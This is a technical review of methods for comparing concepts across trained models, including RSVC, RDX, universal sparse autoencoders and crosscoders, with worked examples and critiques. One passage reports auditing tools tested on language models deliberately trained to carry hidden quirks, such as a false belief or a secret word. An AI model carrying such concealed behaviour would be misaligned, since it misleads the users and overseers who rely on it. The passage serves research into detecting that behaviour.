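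### Comparisons between trained models

Kondapaneni and colleagues compared four pairs of models at the layer before the classifier. Three pairs were ImageNet classifiers: ResNet-18 with the larger ResNet-50, ResNet-50 with ViT-Small, and ViT-Small with ViT-Large. The fourth was DINO with MAE, both trained further to classify the birds in NABirds.

They also measured how important each concept is to the model that has it. They raised the concept coefficients from zero to their real values in 30 steps and measured at each step how strongly the classifier's output responded to each coefficient. A concept with high importance and low similarity affects one model's decisions but is hard to predict from the other model.

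Most concepts scored above 0.6. This is modest agreement, since a correlation of 0.6 accounts for only 36% of the variance in the coefficients. In every pair except DINO and MAE, several concepts of medium or high importance had low or medium similarity. Kondapaneni and colleagues attribute most of the difference between models to concepts of medium importance and medium similarity. The few concepts that are very important and very dissimilar are easier to illustrate but account for less of the difference.

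One concept from ViT-Large responds to grey whales lying parallel to the water's surface. The regression from ViT-Small predicts too low a value for images of a whale's back and too high a value for images of whales raising their heads or tails out of the water. ViT-Small apparently separates calm whales from breaching ones less clearly than ViT-Large does. The two networks have the same general design and similar training, so size is the most obvious explanation, but one example doesn't show that larger models generally make finer distinctions.

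DINO and MAE had an average similarity of 0.80 in both directions, and repeating the bird training with another random seed gave 0.80 again. Two copies of DINO that differed only in the seed for the bird training scored 0.89, so the pretraining method affected similarity more than this seed did. But both copies started from the same pretrained weights, so 0.89 does not measure how similar two independently pretrained DINO models would be. The bird training also gave DINO and MAE the same task, which may have made them more alike than the original models that Vielhaben and colleagues compared.

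One DINO concept isolates the blue jay's tail, and MAE predicts it poorly. The images that the regression weights too heavily seem random, which suggests that MAE has no separate feature for the tail that the regression could use.

Because the correlation score takes less compute, Kondapaneni and colleagues could use it to compare all layers. Similarity was highest in early layers, as Vielhaben and colleagues also found, but rose slightly again towards the output, which is unsurprising in models trained to predict the same classes. The first three layers of DINO resembled the first eight of MAE, so MAE's representation seems to stay close to its early form for more layers.

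### Hands lifting a barbell

Looking only at the images with the largest coefficients can make two models seem to share a concept when they disagree on most other images. The regression minimises squared error, so it gives large coefficients the most weight and may predict the top images well while failing on most others.

Kondapaneni and colleagues therefore also show the images whose predicted coefficients are furthest above and furthest below the real ones, with at most one crop from each image. Suppose a crop of weight plates on a floor has a real coefficient of 0.1 and a predicted one of 1.4. This overestimate suggests that the regression is using plates as a substitute for the concept.

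Kondapaneni and colleagues' main example is a ResNet-50 concept from the barbell class. Its top images show hands and arms lifting a barbell, often next to the uprights of a squat rack. The regression from ViT-Small overestimates the concept's strength in images dominated by weight plates and underestimates it in images with hands, people and squat racks. They conclude that ViT-Small does not represent "hands lifting a barbell" as a specific concept.

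The errors make this interpretation plausible, but they don't show whether the concept depends on the hands or the rack, since both are common in the top images and both are underestimated. Editing the hands out of some photographs and the rack out of others would test this. ViT-Small may also encode hands and barbells separately without encoding their combination in a way that a linear function can use.

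As another check, Kondapaneni and colleagues gave ChatGPT-4o the top images and the overestimated images and asked it to describe both. Its answer for the barbell concept was close to their own. It judged the two sets different in all six examples they report. Without a trial in which both sets come from the same concept, it is unclear how often ChatGPT-4o would find a difference that isn't there.

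### The replacement test

Correlation does not show whether a prediction error affects the model's decisions. It also ignores scale. If the real coefficients are 0, 1 and 2 and the predicted ones are 0.8, 1 and 1.2, the correlation is 1, although the prediction has lost most of the variation. The replacement test addresses both problems by putting the predicted coefficients back into the model.

Kondapaneni and colleagues test one concept at a time. They take the first model's coefficients U and replace one column with the values predicted from the second model. They multiply the result by the concept vectors W to get new representations, which they pass through the first model's classifier. They then repeat the procedure with the values that the first model predicts for its own concept, and compare the two outcomes. Both versions use the same ten concepts, so anything the dictionary fails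 to reconstruct is missing from both.

For example, suppose raising a concept's coefficient by 1 increases the lead of "husky" over "wolf" by 3 points. If the second model's prediction is 0.5 lower than the first model's prediction, "husky" loses 1.5 points of its lead. The decision changes if the lead was below 1.5, and otherwise only the probabilities change. For a concept that the classifier doesn't use, even a large error makes no difference.

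The test has three measures. The first is the distance between the two sets of reconstructed representations, which grew as similarity fell. This is nearly guaranteed, because the distance equals the difference between the predicted coefficients multiplied by the length of the concept vector. The other two measures are more informative. The second is the change in the classifier's output scores (logits), measured by KL divergence, which is a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The third is the share of images on which the classifier's decision stays the same.

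Lower similarity led to larger changes in the logits for important concepts but had no visible effect for unimportant ones. Decisions also changed more often when similarity was low and importance was high. DINO and MAE had relatively high similarity, but small drops in correlation changed their outputs about as much as larger drops did in the other pairs. It isn't clear whether this comes from their pretraining or from the bird dataset.

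These results show that the differences RSVC finds can affect the predictions of the model that has the concept. They do not show how the other model classifies images, because the replaced values pass only through the first model's classifier. For example, ViT-Small might recognise barbells by their plates as accurately as ResNet-50 recognises them by hands.

### Limits of predicting concepts

RSVC extracts concepts separately for each class, so it can't show whether a stripes concept is the same for zebras, tigers and shirts. A broad feature such as "animal" may not appear, because it hardly varies among crops from a single animal class. The method also needs a classifier to select the images, so DINO and MAE needed further training first. Because it uses the CLS token of enlarged crops, its results are weak evidence about the patch tokens of a whole image.

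Ten concepts also describe some models better than others. The reconstruction error was 927 for ViT-Small, 1,651 for ViT-Large, 191 for DINO and 657 for MAE. These figures depend on the width and scale of the representations, so they don't rank the models fairly. Error relative to each representation's total variance would be more useful. Kondapaneni and colleagues acknowledge that differences in reconstruction may explain some of their similarity results. They also found that extracting 20 concepts instead of ten disproportionately increased the number of dissimilar ones, so the proportion of model-specific concepts depends partly on how many the researcher extracts.

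A high score doesn't prove that a model encodes the concept, because features that occur together can predict one another. Suppose half the barbell crops show hands, and a squat rack appears in 90% of the crops with hands and 10% of the crops without them. Then a model that encodes racks but not hands predicts the hands concept with a correlation of 0.8, the same as the average for DINO and MAE. Testing on new images doesn't help if hands and racks occur together in those images too.

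Even when the model encodes hands, a successful regression doesn't show that the model uses hands to group images or make decisions. CBA measures how the two models group the same inputs, so a model can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

### Isolating differences directly

*Representational Difference Explanations* (Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona, 2025) starts from the differences between two models rather than either model's concepts. It argues that methods like RSVC, which extract concepts from each model separately, tend to produce partly overlapping concepts that are hard to interpret.

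The paper illustrates the problem with two versions of a small network that recognises handwritten 3s, 5s and 8s, one with 94% accuracy and one with 98%. NMF found a concept for 5s in both, and the top images were practically the same. The important difference was that the weaker network's concept responded more to 3s and 8s than the stronger network's did, but too weakly for those images to appear among the top ones.

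Their method, RDX, looks for images that are close together in model A and far apart in model B. For every image, it ranks all the others by distance in each model. If dA and dB are the ranks of image j as seen from image i, the difference is

G = tanh(γ · (dA − dB) / min(dA, dB))

With γ = 0.1, a pair ranked 1 in one model and 101 in the other scores −1.00, while a pair ranked 500 and 600 scores −0.02. The ranks differ by 100 in both cases, but the first pair are nearest neighbours in one model and the second pair are distant in both.

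RDX then turns each difference G into a link of strength exp(−5G), which is about 148 for the first pair and 1.1 for the second. It averages the two directions of each link and groups the images by spectral clustering, which divides a network into balanced parts while cutting as little total link strength as possible. RDX discards the group with the weakest links, where the models differ little, and shows nine strongly linked images from each of the other groups. Reversing A and B gives the groups specific to B.

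Some of these differences are only in emphasis. RDX therefore has an optional first step that linearly transforms one model's representation to maximise its CKA with the other's. Kondapaneni and colleagues compared CLIP with a version further trained to classify species in photographs from iNaturalist, a platform for wildlife observations. RDX initially selected a group of maples in autumn colours that was distinct in CLIP, but no longer did so after the transformation. Both models contain the information, but only CLIP gives it much weight. RSVC would tend to miss such a difference because its regression can reweight the columns freely.

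RDX did well when the difference was known in advance. In one test, each bird photograph was represented by 112 scores for features such as wing pattern, and one copy of the data lacked the score for spotted wings. The groups specific to the reduced copy mixed birds with and without spots, while those specific to the full copy mostly showed spotted wings. A variant of NMF gave almost identical images for both copies, and those images were unrelated to spots.

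RDX also scored higher than KMeans, PCA, NMF and SAEs on the share of image pairs in a group that are closer in one model than in the other. RDX selects its images by almost the same criterion, so this result is less persuasive than the bird test. The SAEs had only three or five concepts each, far fewer than researchers normally use, and the comparison left out RSVC.

RDX was used to compare DINO and DINOv2 on photographs of gibbons, siamangs and spider monkeys. The groups it found in DINOv2 mostly matched the kind of animal, with separate groups for tan and white-cheeked gibbons. DINO's groups more often reflected the setting, such as fences, grass or distant trees. Kondapaneni and colleagues suggest that DINOv2 would be better at fine distinctions. But linear classifiers trained on the two representations reached 92.1% accuracy for DINOv2 and 91.8% for DINO on these three classes, so the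 difference in organisation barely affected accuracy there.

The further-trained CLIP was more accurate than the original on four species of maple (79.6% against 75.2%). In four of the five groups specific to the further-trained model, all nine images showed a single species, while every group specific to the original contained a mix of species. In this case, training on labels made the groups follow biological categories more closely. This is contrary to the general decline in semantic organisation that Vielhaben and colleagues propose.

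RDX has to store the distance between every pair of images, and Kondapaneni and colleagues used it on about 5,000 images at most, usually from a few similar classes. It also divides gradual features such as roundness into separate groups. The researcher sets the number of groups beforehand, so RDX returns that many even for two nearly identical models. Running it on two copies of a model trained from different seeds would show what these groups look like when the models differ little.

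## Learning one dictionary for several models

*Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues, 2025) builds a common list of concepts for several models by training one SAE, called a universal SAE (USAE), on all of them at once. RSVC starts from one model's concepts, RDX starts from the images that two models arrange differently, and neither produces such a list.

### One training step

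A USAE has a separate encoder and dictionary for each model, because the models' columns don't correspond and their widths can differ. The models share only the numbering of the concepts. If A_i stands for the representations of model i, then

Z = TopK(encoder_i(A_i)),  Â_j = Z D_j for every model j

loss = Σ_j ‖A_j − Â_j‖

One model's encoder produces the code Z, and each dictionary D_j uses that same code to reconstruct its own model's representations.

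Each training step starts with one model picked at random, say SigLIP. Suppose its encoder represents a zebra patch as 2.0 of concept 57 and 1.0 of concept 210. SigLIP, DINOv2 and the supervised ViT each have their own dictionary vectors for these concepts, so each model's reconstruction is twice its vector 57 plus its vector 210. The loss is the sum of the errors between these reconstructions and the tokens that the models computed for the patch. If the errors are 0.4 for SigLIP, 0.9 for DINOv2 and 0.7 for the ViT, the loss is 2.0. The optimiser then adjusts only the selected model's encoder and dictionary, here SigLIP's, to reduce this loss.

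Thasarathan and colleagues chose this procedure as a compromise. Encoding with every model at every step takes too much memory, and training on random pairs of models converged slowly.

SigLIP's dictionary affects only SigLIP's own error, the 0.4. The other two errors therefore act on SigLIP's encoder, which has to learn codes that the other dictionaries can already use. (This assumes that the program clears old gradients at each step, which the published pseudocode doesn't show.)

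The loss rewards translation, rebuilding one model's representation from another model's concept activations, but never directly compares the two models' concept activations. With 6,144 concept vectors in at most 768 dimensions, two different sets of active concepts can add up to nearly the same representation. Good translation therefore doesn't guarantee concept consistency, which means that the same numbered concept is active for the same input in both models. For this reason, Dhimoila and colleagues classify USAEs as a translation method, and their benchmark confirms that one property can occur without the other.

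### Rebuilding one model from another

Thasarathan and colleagues trained a USAE on the final layers of DINOv2, SigLIP and a ViT trained to classify ImageNet. They used ImageNet's training images to train the USAE and made their measurements on the validation images. SigLIP has no CLS token, so they removed the other models' CLS tokens, and all the results are about patch tokens. They interpolated DINOv2's tokens to the same grid of 16 × 16-pixel patches as the other models, and standardised each model's representations so that a model with larger values wouldn't dominate the loss.

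The next table gives approximate R² scores for separately trained SAEs and for the USAE. R² is the share of a representation's variance that the reconstruction captures, so always predicting the average vector scores 0 and a perfect reconstruction scores 1. The USAE scores appear to be for each model rebuilt from its own code. The last two columns give scores on photographs of textures (the DTD dataset) and of celebrities' faces (CelebA), without further training.

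| Model | Separate SAE | USAE, ImageNet | USAE, textures | USAE, faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.8 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| SigLIP | 0.7 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| ViT | 0.7 | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.45 |

Sharing a code reduces each model's accuracy slightly. The dictionary also works on unfamiliar kinds of images, although the ViT's score drops by about a quarter.

When Thasarathan and colleagues reconstructed one model's activations from another model's code, R² was lower than with the model's own code but positive for every pair. The models therefore share some information that the USAE can use. But a positive R² only means that the reconstruction is more accurate than always predicting the average vector, and a code that did little more than separate objects from backgrounds could achieve that. To find out how many concepts the models share, one has to look at when each concept is active.

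### Firing entropy

Thasarathan and colleagues say that a concept fires in a model when its coefficient for a patch exceeds a threshold. For each concept, they count the firings in each of the M models and convert the counts into shares p₁, …, p_M that add up to 1. The firing entropy is

FE = −(1 / log M) · Σ p_i log p_i

where a share of 0 contributes nothing. For a concept with 500 firings in DINOv2, 500 in SigLIP and none in the ViT, the shares are ½, ½ and 0. The sum gives log 2, and dividing by log 3 gives 0.63. Here are some other cases:

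| Firings in the three models | Firing entropy |
|---|---|
| 500, 500, 500 | 1.00 |
| 500, 500, 0 | 0.63 |
| 780, 110, 110 | 0.62 |
| 960, 20, 20 | 0.18 |
| 500, 0, 0 | 0 |

The entropies of the USAE's concepts had two peaks. More than 1,000 of the 6,144 concepts were at the maximum of 1, firing about equally often in all three models. The second peak was near 0.6, which is about the entropy of a concept that fires equally often in two models and never in the third. Thasarathan and colleagues interpret this peak as concepts that fire mainly in two of the models. That is the most natural explanation, but the third row of the table shows that a concept with most of its firings in a single model can have nearly the same entropy. The three shares would distinguish these cases for any given concept.

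Few concepts had an entropy below 0.2, which requires one model to account for about 95% of the firings. On the texture photographs, the entropy distribution had a third peak, for concepts that fire in only one model. How model-specific a concept looks therefore depends partly on the images.

### Firing on the same patches

A concept can fire at the same rate in several models but on different patches. If concept 57 fires on 500 zebra patches in DINOv2, 500 sky patches in SigLIP and 500 wheel patches in the ViT, its entropy is still 1.

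Thasarathan and colleagues therefore also count co-fires, the patches on which a concept fires in all three models. The co-fire proportion for a model is the number of co-fires divided by the number of times the concept fires in that model. In the example, the proportion is 0. If the three sets of 500 patches had 150 patches in common, it would be 0.3.

The average co-fire proportion was 0.266 for DINOv2, 0.326 for the ViT and 0.344 for SigLIP. When a concept fires in one model, it fires in both of the others about 30% of the time on average. This is far from the ideal, in which each dictionary entry means the same thing in every model, but it's far above chance for rare concepts. If a concept fired independently on 1% of the patches in each model, the expected proportion would be 0.01², or 0.0001. For a concept that fires on half of all patches, chance would give 0.25, so co-firing is weak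 evidence that a very common concept is shared.

The measure is also strict because it requires all three models to fire. If SigLIP and the ViT each fire, independently of each other, on 55% of the patches where DINOv2 does, the proportion for DINOv2 is 0.55², which is again about 0.3. The models may agree better in pairs than the averages suggest.

For any one concept, the number of co-fires is the same for all three models, so DINOv2's proportion is lower only when the concept fires on more patches in DINOv2. DINOv2's lower average therefore can't establish that SigLIP and the ViT share more concepts with each other, though Thasarathan and colleagues take it as a sign that they do. Counting co-fires separately for each pair of models would test the claim directly.

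### Are shared concepts more important?

The 100 or so concepts that contribute most to reconstruction had much higher co-fire proportions than average, between 50% and 80%. They include the colours yellow and blue, thin wiry objects, bolts, dogs' faces without the eyes, and the open mouths of animals.

Thasarathan and colleagues measured importance by a concept's energy,

energy = ‖(average coefficient) × (concept vector)‖²

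and compared it with the number of co-fires. The correlation was 0.63 for all concepts and 0.89 for those with more than 1,000 co-fires. They conclude that the most important concepts are also highly universal.

Part of this correlation arises because both quantities grow with how often a concept fires. Suppose two concepts have vectors of length 1, a coefficient of 2 whenever they fire, and a co-fire proportion of 0.3. Out of a million patches, the first fires on 1% and the second on 10%. The first then has 3,000 co-fires and an energy of (0.01 × 2)² = 0.0004, while the second has 30,000 co-fires and an energy of 0.04. The second scores higher on both measures, although both concepts are equally universal.

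The high proportions among the top 100 concepts are better evidence, since a proportion doesn't automatically grow with the number of firings, although the proportion expected by chance does. A fair test would compare concepts that fire equally often and check whether those with higher energy still co-fire more. Energy also measures only how much a concept contributes to rebuilding the representation, which may differ from its importance for classifying an image.

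### Concepts found in only one model

Thasarathan and colleagues looked for model-specific concepts among those with low firing entropy. The ones that fired only in DINOv2 mostly concern space and geometry. Some respond to lines that converge towards a vanishing point, such as the edges of a road. Others respond to scenes tilted left or right, groups of objects at different depths, or surfaces that slope uphill in the background. Others respond to parts of solid shapes, including corners, the top faces of boxes and the brims of domes.

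DINOv2's training plausibly explains this, because knowing a scene's layout helps a model match different crops of an image and fill in missing patches. Naming the main object or matching an image to a caption seldom requires it.

In SigLIP, several low-entropy concepts combine a thing with its written form. One responds to star shapes and to the word "star", or some of its letters, on signs and bottle caps. Another responds to musical instruments and to printed notes. Thasarathan and colleagues trained the USAE only on SigLIP's image representations, so this link between pictures and writing must come from the image network. Gjølbye and colleagues similarly found that CLIP and SigLIP 2 group images of written words by meaning, while the DINOv2 models they tested do not.

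These examples were chosen by eye from a small group of concepts, and there is no count of how many DINOv2-only concepts are geometric. Calling a concept "only in DINOv2" means just that the other two encoders don't activate it. SigLIP may encode converging lines through a combination of other concepts, or in the part of its representation that the USAE doesn't reconstruct. Predicting the concept's DINOv2 coefficient from SigLIP's patch tokens, as RSVC does with CLS tokens, would show whether SigLIP lacks the information.

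### One image per model for the same concept

Even when a concept fires in all three models, it may not respond to quite the same thing in each. Thasarathan and colleagues examine this with coordinated activation maximisation. For a concept k, they start an image for each model and repeatedly adjust its pixels to maximise

(coefficient of concept k) − λ · R(image)

where R penalises unnatural images and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the procedure often ends in noise that activates the concept strongly but looks like nothing. The models share their numbering, so the resulting images can be compared side by side without any matching.

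The images for concepts such as curves, crosses, round objects and keypads were recognisably similar across models. However, simple patterns appeared at a larger scale in DINOv2's images than in the others, and DINOv2's curves concept responded most strongly to large curves. For a concept that responds to brown grass in photographs, some models' images also contained birds. This suggests that the concept in those models also includes an animal that often appears in such grass, which the photographs alone hadn't revealed.

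An optimised image shows an extreme case that may never occur in a photograph, so it is best to treat these differences as hypotheses. Adding birds to ordinary photographs of grass could test whether they raise the brown-grass coefficient.

### Why the loss favours shared concepts

The TopK rule allows only a few active concepts per patch, so the code has limited places for concepts. Suppose SigLIP's encoder has one place left. A shared concept would reduce the error by 1 in each of the three models, while a SigLIP-only concept would reduce only SigLIP's error, by 2. Training favours the shared concept because it lowers the total loss by 3 rather than 2, even though the SigLIP-only concept describes SigLIP better.

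The small number of low-entropy concepts is therefore partly a result of the method, so it can't be used to estimate how much of each representation is model-specific. But a concept that is included in the dictionary despite this disadvantage, as the geometric ones in DINOv2 were, probably accounts for much of that model's representation.

The same pressure could explain why a USAE's concepts differ from those of ordinary SAEs. Thasarathan and colleagues trained a separate SAE on each model, used the Hungarian algorithm to pair its concept vectors with the USAE's, and counted a cosine similarity above 0.5 as a match. Only 23% of the concepts matched for SigLIP, 26% for DINOv2 and 38% for the ViT. They conclude that universal training finds concepts that may not emerge when each model is analysed separately.

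This conclusion needs a stronger baseline than the random vectors Thasarathan and colleagues used, which gave no matches. Two SAEs trained on the same model with different seeds also have many concepts that don't match. If two separate SAEs for SigLIP matched on only 30% of their concepts, we could infer little about universal training from the USAE's 23%. Without a comparison between two such SAEs, it isn't clear how many of the unmatched concepts are new and how many are due to retraining alone.

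The 1,000 concepts with the most co-fires were closer to those of the separate SAEs, with an average cosine similarity of 0.65 for DINOv2, 0.52 for the ViT and 0.40 for SigLIP. Fel and colleagues measured an average of 0.54 between TopK SAEs trained on DINOv2 with different seeds, although they used 2,000 concepts and did not select the most common ones. The concepts that co-fire most in DINOv2 therefore seem to be about as reproducible as one can expect from this kind of SAE, but the evidence for the rest of the dictionary is weaker.

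### Crosscoders

A crosscoder also has one list of concepts and a separate dictionary for each model, but it forms its code from all the models together. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced it for language models. The crosscoder results below also come from language models, except for those of Dhimoila and colleagues and some tests on artificial data. For two models A and B with representations a and b of the same input, the original version computes

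f = ReLU(aE_A + bE_B + offset),  â = fW_A,  b̂ = fW_B

where ReLU sets negative values to zero, and the reconstructions leave out constant offsets. The loss adds the squared errors of both reconstructions and a sparsity penalty,

λ Σ_k f_k (‖w_k^A‖ + ‖w_k^B‖)

where w_k^A and w_k^B are the two models' vectors for concept k.

A crosscoder sums its encoders' outputs, so both models have the same code and a co-fire count would be meaningless. The sum also doesn't show how much each model contributed to a concept's score. A score of 3.0 may consist of 1.5 from each model, or of 3.0 from A and nothing from B. In the second case, B's encoder on its own would not activate the concept. Dhimoila and colleagues found that a crosscoder's separate encoders generally can't translate between models and don't keep concepts consistent. A crosscoder therefore needs every model's representation of an input,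 whereas a USAE can start from any one of them.

To decide which model a concept belongs to, researchers compare the lengths of its two vectors:

relative norm = ‖w_k^A‖ / (‖w_k^A‖ + ‖w_k^B‖)

A value near 1 suggests that only A uses the concept, a value near 0 that only B does, and a value near ½ that both do.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million concepts on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and of the base model that Anthropic fine-tuned to make it. The relative norms clearly divided the concepts into one shared group and two model-specific groups of between four and five thousand concepts each. Most of the model-specific concepts had no obvious meaning, so it was hard to tell from them what fine-tuning had added and removed.

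### Concepts falsely labelled model-specific

Part of the clean division between shared and model-specific concepts came from the sparsity penalty. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) identify two ways the penalty can make a shared concept look specific to one model.

They call the first complete shrinkage. Suppose a concept is active with a coefficient of 1, and contributes a vector of length 1.0 to the chat model and one of length 0.15 to the base model. If the crosscoder gives the base model a concept vector of length d in the right direction, the loss for that model is

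(0.15 − d)² + λd.

With the coefficient fixed and λ = 0.4, the loss for the base model is smallest at length d = 0, because any increase in d adds more to the penalty than it removes from the reconstruction error. For the chat model, the best length is 0.8. The concept therefore appears purely chat-specific by relative norm, although the base model encodes it at 15% of the chat model's strength.

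The other problem, latent decoupling, can affect concepts that are equally strong in both models. A crosscoder could describe such a concept with one shared entry whose two vectors each have length 1, which gives a penalty of λ(1 + 1) = 2λ. It could also use two entries, one with a vector only for the base model and one with a vector only for the chat model, each with a penalty of λ. The total penalty is the same, so the crosscoder may report two model-specific concepts where there is one shared concept. Minder and colleagues found pairs of this kind, with vectors that pointed in exactly the same direction.

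Their test for such errors, Latent Scaling, does not use the vector that the crosscoder learned for the base model. It finds the multiple of a supposedly chat-only concept's contribution that best explains the base model's actual representations, then divides it by the corresponding multiple for the chat model. A ratio near 0 means that the concept is absent from the base model, and a ratio near 1 means that it is equally present in both. In the shrinkage example, the ratio is 0.15. Applying the test separately to the crosscoder's reconstruction and to its reconstruction error shows which of the two problems has occurred.

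On the language model Gemma 2 2B, a crosscoder with the original penalty found 3,176 chat-only concepts, most of which failed the test. Minder and colleagues then trained a crosscoder with BatchTopK, which limits the number of active concepts and puts no penalty on the length of their vectors. Dropping the penalty removes the cause of shrinkage, and the limit discourages decoupling because two entries take up two places instead of one. Most of the chat-only concepts this crosscoder found passed the test.

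They also tested whether the concepts affect behaviour by adding the chat model's concepts to the base model's representations and passing the result through the chat model's remaining layers. With BatchTopK, the half of the concepts that the relative norm ranked as most chat-specific closed 50% of the gap to the real chat model over the first nine tokens of a reply, while the other half closed 6%. With the original penalty, the ranking didn't identify the more important half. Over complete replies, though, the part that the crosscoders failed to reconstruct contained at least as much of the behavioural difference as their dictionaries did.

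*Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) later adopted this remedy, BatchTopK, and extended the comparison of vector lengths to any number of models. A concept that M models use equally gets a score of 1/M for each model.

Complete shrinkage shouldn't affect a USAE, because it uses TopK and its model-specificity measure is based on firing. Something like decoupling still could, since the same visual feature may have one dictionary entry in DINOv2 and another in SigLIP. The translation loss discourages this but doesn't rule it out. Latent Scaling could test for it with a small change. Because independently trained models have vectors in different spaces, one would first have to fit a vector in SigLIP's space to the DINOv2 concept's activity.

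### Reserving space for each model

BatchTopK corrects false differences but strengthens the preference for shared concepts, because a shared concept can now help two models while taking up only one place in the code. Even with the original penalty, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that model-specific concepts were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and that many responded to several unrelated things. They attribute this to competition with shared concepts, because a concept that helps only one model has to be active more often to justify its place in the dictionary, and so absorbs several features.

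Tests on an artificial dataset supported this. Model-specific entries were active more often than shared ones when the dictionary had 1,024 entries for 700 true concepts, but not when it had far more entries than concepts. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues consider the smaller dictionary realistic, since even their largest SAEs are too small to hold everything a model represents. As a remedy, they set aside about 4% of the entries for shared concepts and give these entries a much lower penalty, so that they account for most of what the models have in common. Most of the model-specific concepts then had a single clear meaning.

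*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) divides the dictionary into three fixed parts: one for model A, one for model B and one for both. Concepts in A's part have no vector in B, so B's reconstruction error can't pull them towards shared features. On artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, this version recovered more of the model-specific ones than an ordinary crosscoder, but also wrongly labelled more concepts as model-specific.

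They then compared the language models Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, reserving 5% of the dictionary for model-specific concepts. They found a concept in Qwen's part that controls alignment with the Chinese Communist Party's positions, and a concept in Llama's part for American exceptionalism. Strengthening either concept changed the answers of its own model and had almost no effect on the other. Across five training runs that varied the random seed and the size of the reserved parts, the Chinese Communist Party concept appeared in all five and the American exceptionalism concept in four. However, most of the supposedly model-specific concepts did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour.

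Jiralerspong and Bricken accept the extra false alarms because they want to screen new models for unexpected behaviour, where overlooking a difference is worse than checking one too many. For a general comparison of two vision transformers, false alarms matter more. The researcher also chooses the size of the reserved parts, which exist however similar the models are, so their size doesn't measure how much the models differ. Jiralerspong and Bricken also point out that a model-specific concept is a direction without a direct linear counterpart in the other model. The other model may still represent the idea in a different form.

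When one model is a fine-tuned copy of the other, *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the base model's representation from the fine-tuned model's, and adds a loss that makes the non-shared 80% of the dictionary explain the difference. This helps with small, rare changes, which an ordinary crosscoder tends to miss because they contribute so little to the reconstruction error. In ten language models deliberately trained to have quirks, such as a false belief or a secret word, the method found concepts that could strengthen or weaken the trained behaviour. It could suit a comparison of DINO before and after training on birds. It can't compare DINO with CLIP, because the columns of their representations don't correspond, so subtracting one from the other is meaningless.

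For vision models, Zhu and Luo (2026), in *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, combine a shared dictionary with a private one for each model. They object that USAEs align only the numbers of the concepts, while each model keeps its own vectors. Their method first maps all the models into one space by fixed random projections. A single encoder then computes a code z for each token, and a learned gate g, with a value between 0 and 1 for every concept, divides it:

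shared part = g · z,  private part = (1 − g) · z

One dictionary decodes the shared part for all the models, and each model has a private dictionary that decodes its private part. Another loss rewards overlap between different models' shared codes for the same patch. Unlike a USAE, the method therefore trains directly for concept consistency.

On ViT, SigLIP and DINOv2, the full reconstruction reached an average R² of 0.60. The shared dictionary alone reached 0.54 and the private ones alone 0.11. Zhu and Luo conclude that the shared dictionary captures most of what can be reconstructed. But this split partly results from training, since one of their losses rewards reconstruction from the shared dictionary alone.

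If three models had the same shared code for a patch, the shared dictionary would give all three the same reconstruction. But independent random projections make the models' vectors for a patch nearly perpendicular to each other, so a single reconstruction can explain on average only a third of the variance of the three. An R² of 0.54 is well above that, so the models must be using noticeably different codes, unless the score counts differences between the models' average vectors as explained variance. Some shared entries may be active mainly in one model, even though every model has access to them. Counting how often each entry fires in each model, and on which patches, would show how many entries the models use in common.

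## Checking that matched concepts really correspond

Two models can have a common dictionary and a common numbering without sharing concepts one for one. Dhimoila and colleagues therefore separate translation (rebuilding one model's representation from the other's concept activations) from concept consistency (the same numbered concepts being active in both), which other work often treats as one property. Each can hold for individual inputs or only in distribution, which gives four cases. ("Concept consistency" isn't a standard term. Liao, Yang and Wei (2026), in *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, use it for how coherently concepts cover the regions of an image in a single model.)

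### Four losses

Let a and b be the representations that models A and B compute for the same image, E_A and E_B the two encoders, and D_B the dictionary of model B. For individual inputs, the losses are

translation loss = average of ‖D_B(E_A(a)) − b‖²

consistency loss = average of ‖E_A(a) − E_B(b)‖²

The first compares two vectors in B's representation space, and the second compares two codes concept by concept. The same translation loss applies from B to A.

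The other two losses ignore which a belongs to which b:

translation in distribution = MMD(all D_B(E_A(a)), all b)

consistency in distribution = MMD(all E_A(a), all E_B(b))

MMD, the maximum mean discrepancy, measures how much two collections of vectors differ as a whole. Dhimoila and colleagues compute it by projecting both collections onto many random directions and comparing the distributions of the projected values. For codes, the directions are the individual concepts. As with firing entropy, a concept that is active on zebras in one model and on trains in the other can have a loss of 0 if it is active equally often and equally strongly in both.

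The distribution losses are meant for data without pairs, such as photographs and unrelated captions. A researcher comparing two vision transformers doesn't need them, because running every image through both models produces pairs.

### How translation can succeed without consistency

Suppose DINOv2 and SigLIP both encode stripes, but DINOv2's encoder uses concept 12 for them and SigLIP's uses concept 47. Each model's dictionary contains that model's stripe vector twice, at positions 12 and 47. For a zebra photo, DINOv2's code has the value 2.0 at position 12, and SigLIP's has 2.0 at position 47.

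Decoding DINOv2's code with SigLIP's dictionary gives twice SigLIP's vector 12, which is a stripe vector, so the translation is perfect. Translation in the other direction is also perfect, so the translation loss is 0. But the consistency loss is 2² + 2² = 8, because the codes differ by 2 at two positions. Someone who looks at the images for concept 12 will find stripes in DINOv2 and nothing in SigLIP, and may wrongly conclude that only DINOv2 encodes stripes.

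Dhimoila and colleagues describe how training can produce duplicate concepts. If the two encoders first learn stripes at different concept numbers, each dictionary can lower the translation loss by copying its stripe vector to the other model's number. Any small step away from this solution would worsen reconstruction, translation or sparsity, so training can get stuck. Unlike a crosscoder with BatchTopK, a USAE does not discourage such duplicates, because each encoder has its own limit on active concepts.

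In theory, translation and consistency are equivalent under two conditions. The first is perfect reconstruction, so that D_B(E_B(b)) = b. If the codes are consistent, E_A(a) = E_B(b), and decoding both sides with D_B gives

D_B(E_A(a)) = D_B(E_B(b)) = b,

which is translation. The converse also needs D_B to be injective, meaning that it never turns two different codes into the same vector. If translation holds, D_B(E_A(a)) and D_B(E_B(b)) both equal b, so an injective D_B forces the two codes to be equal.

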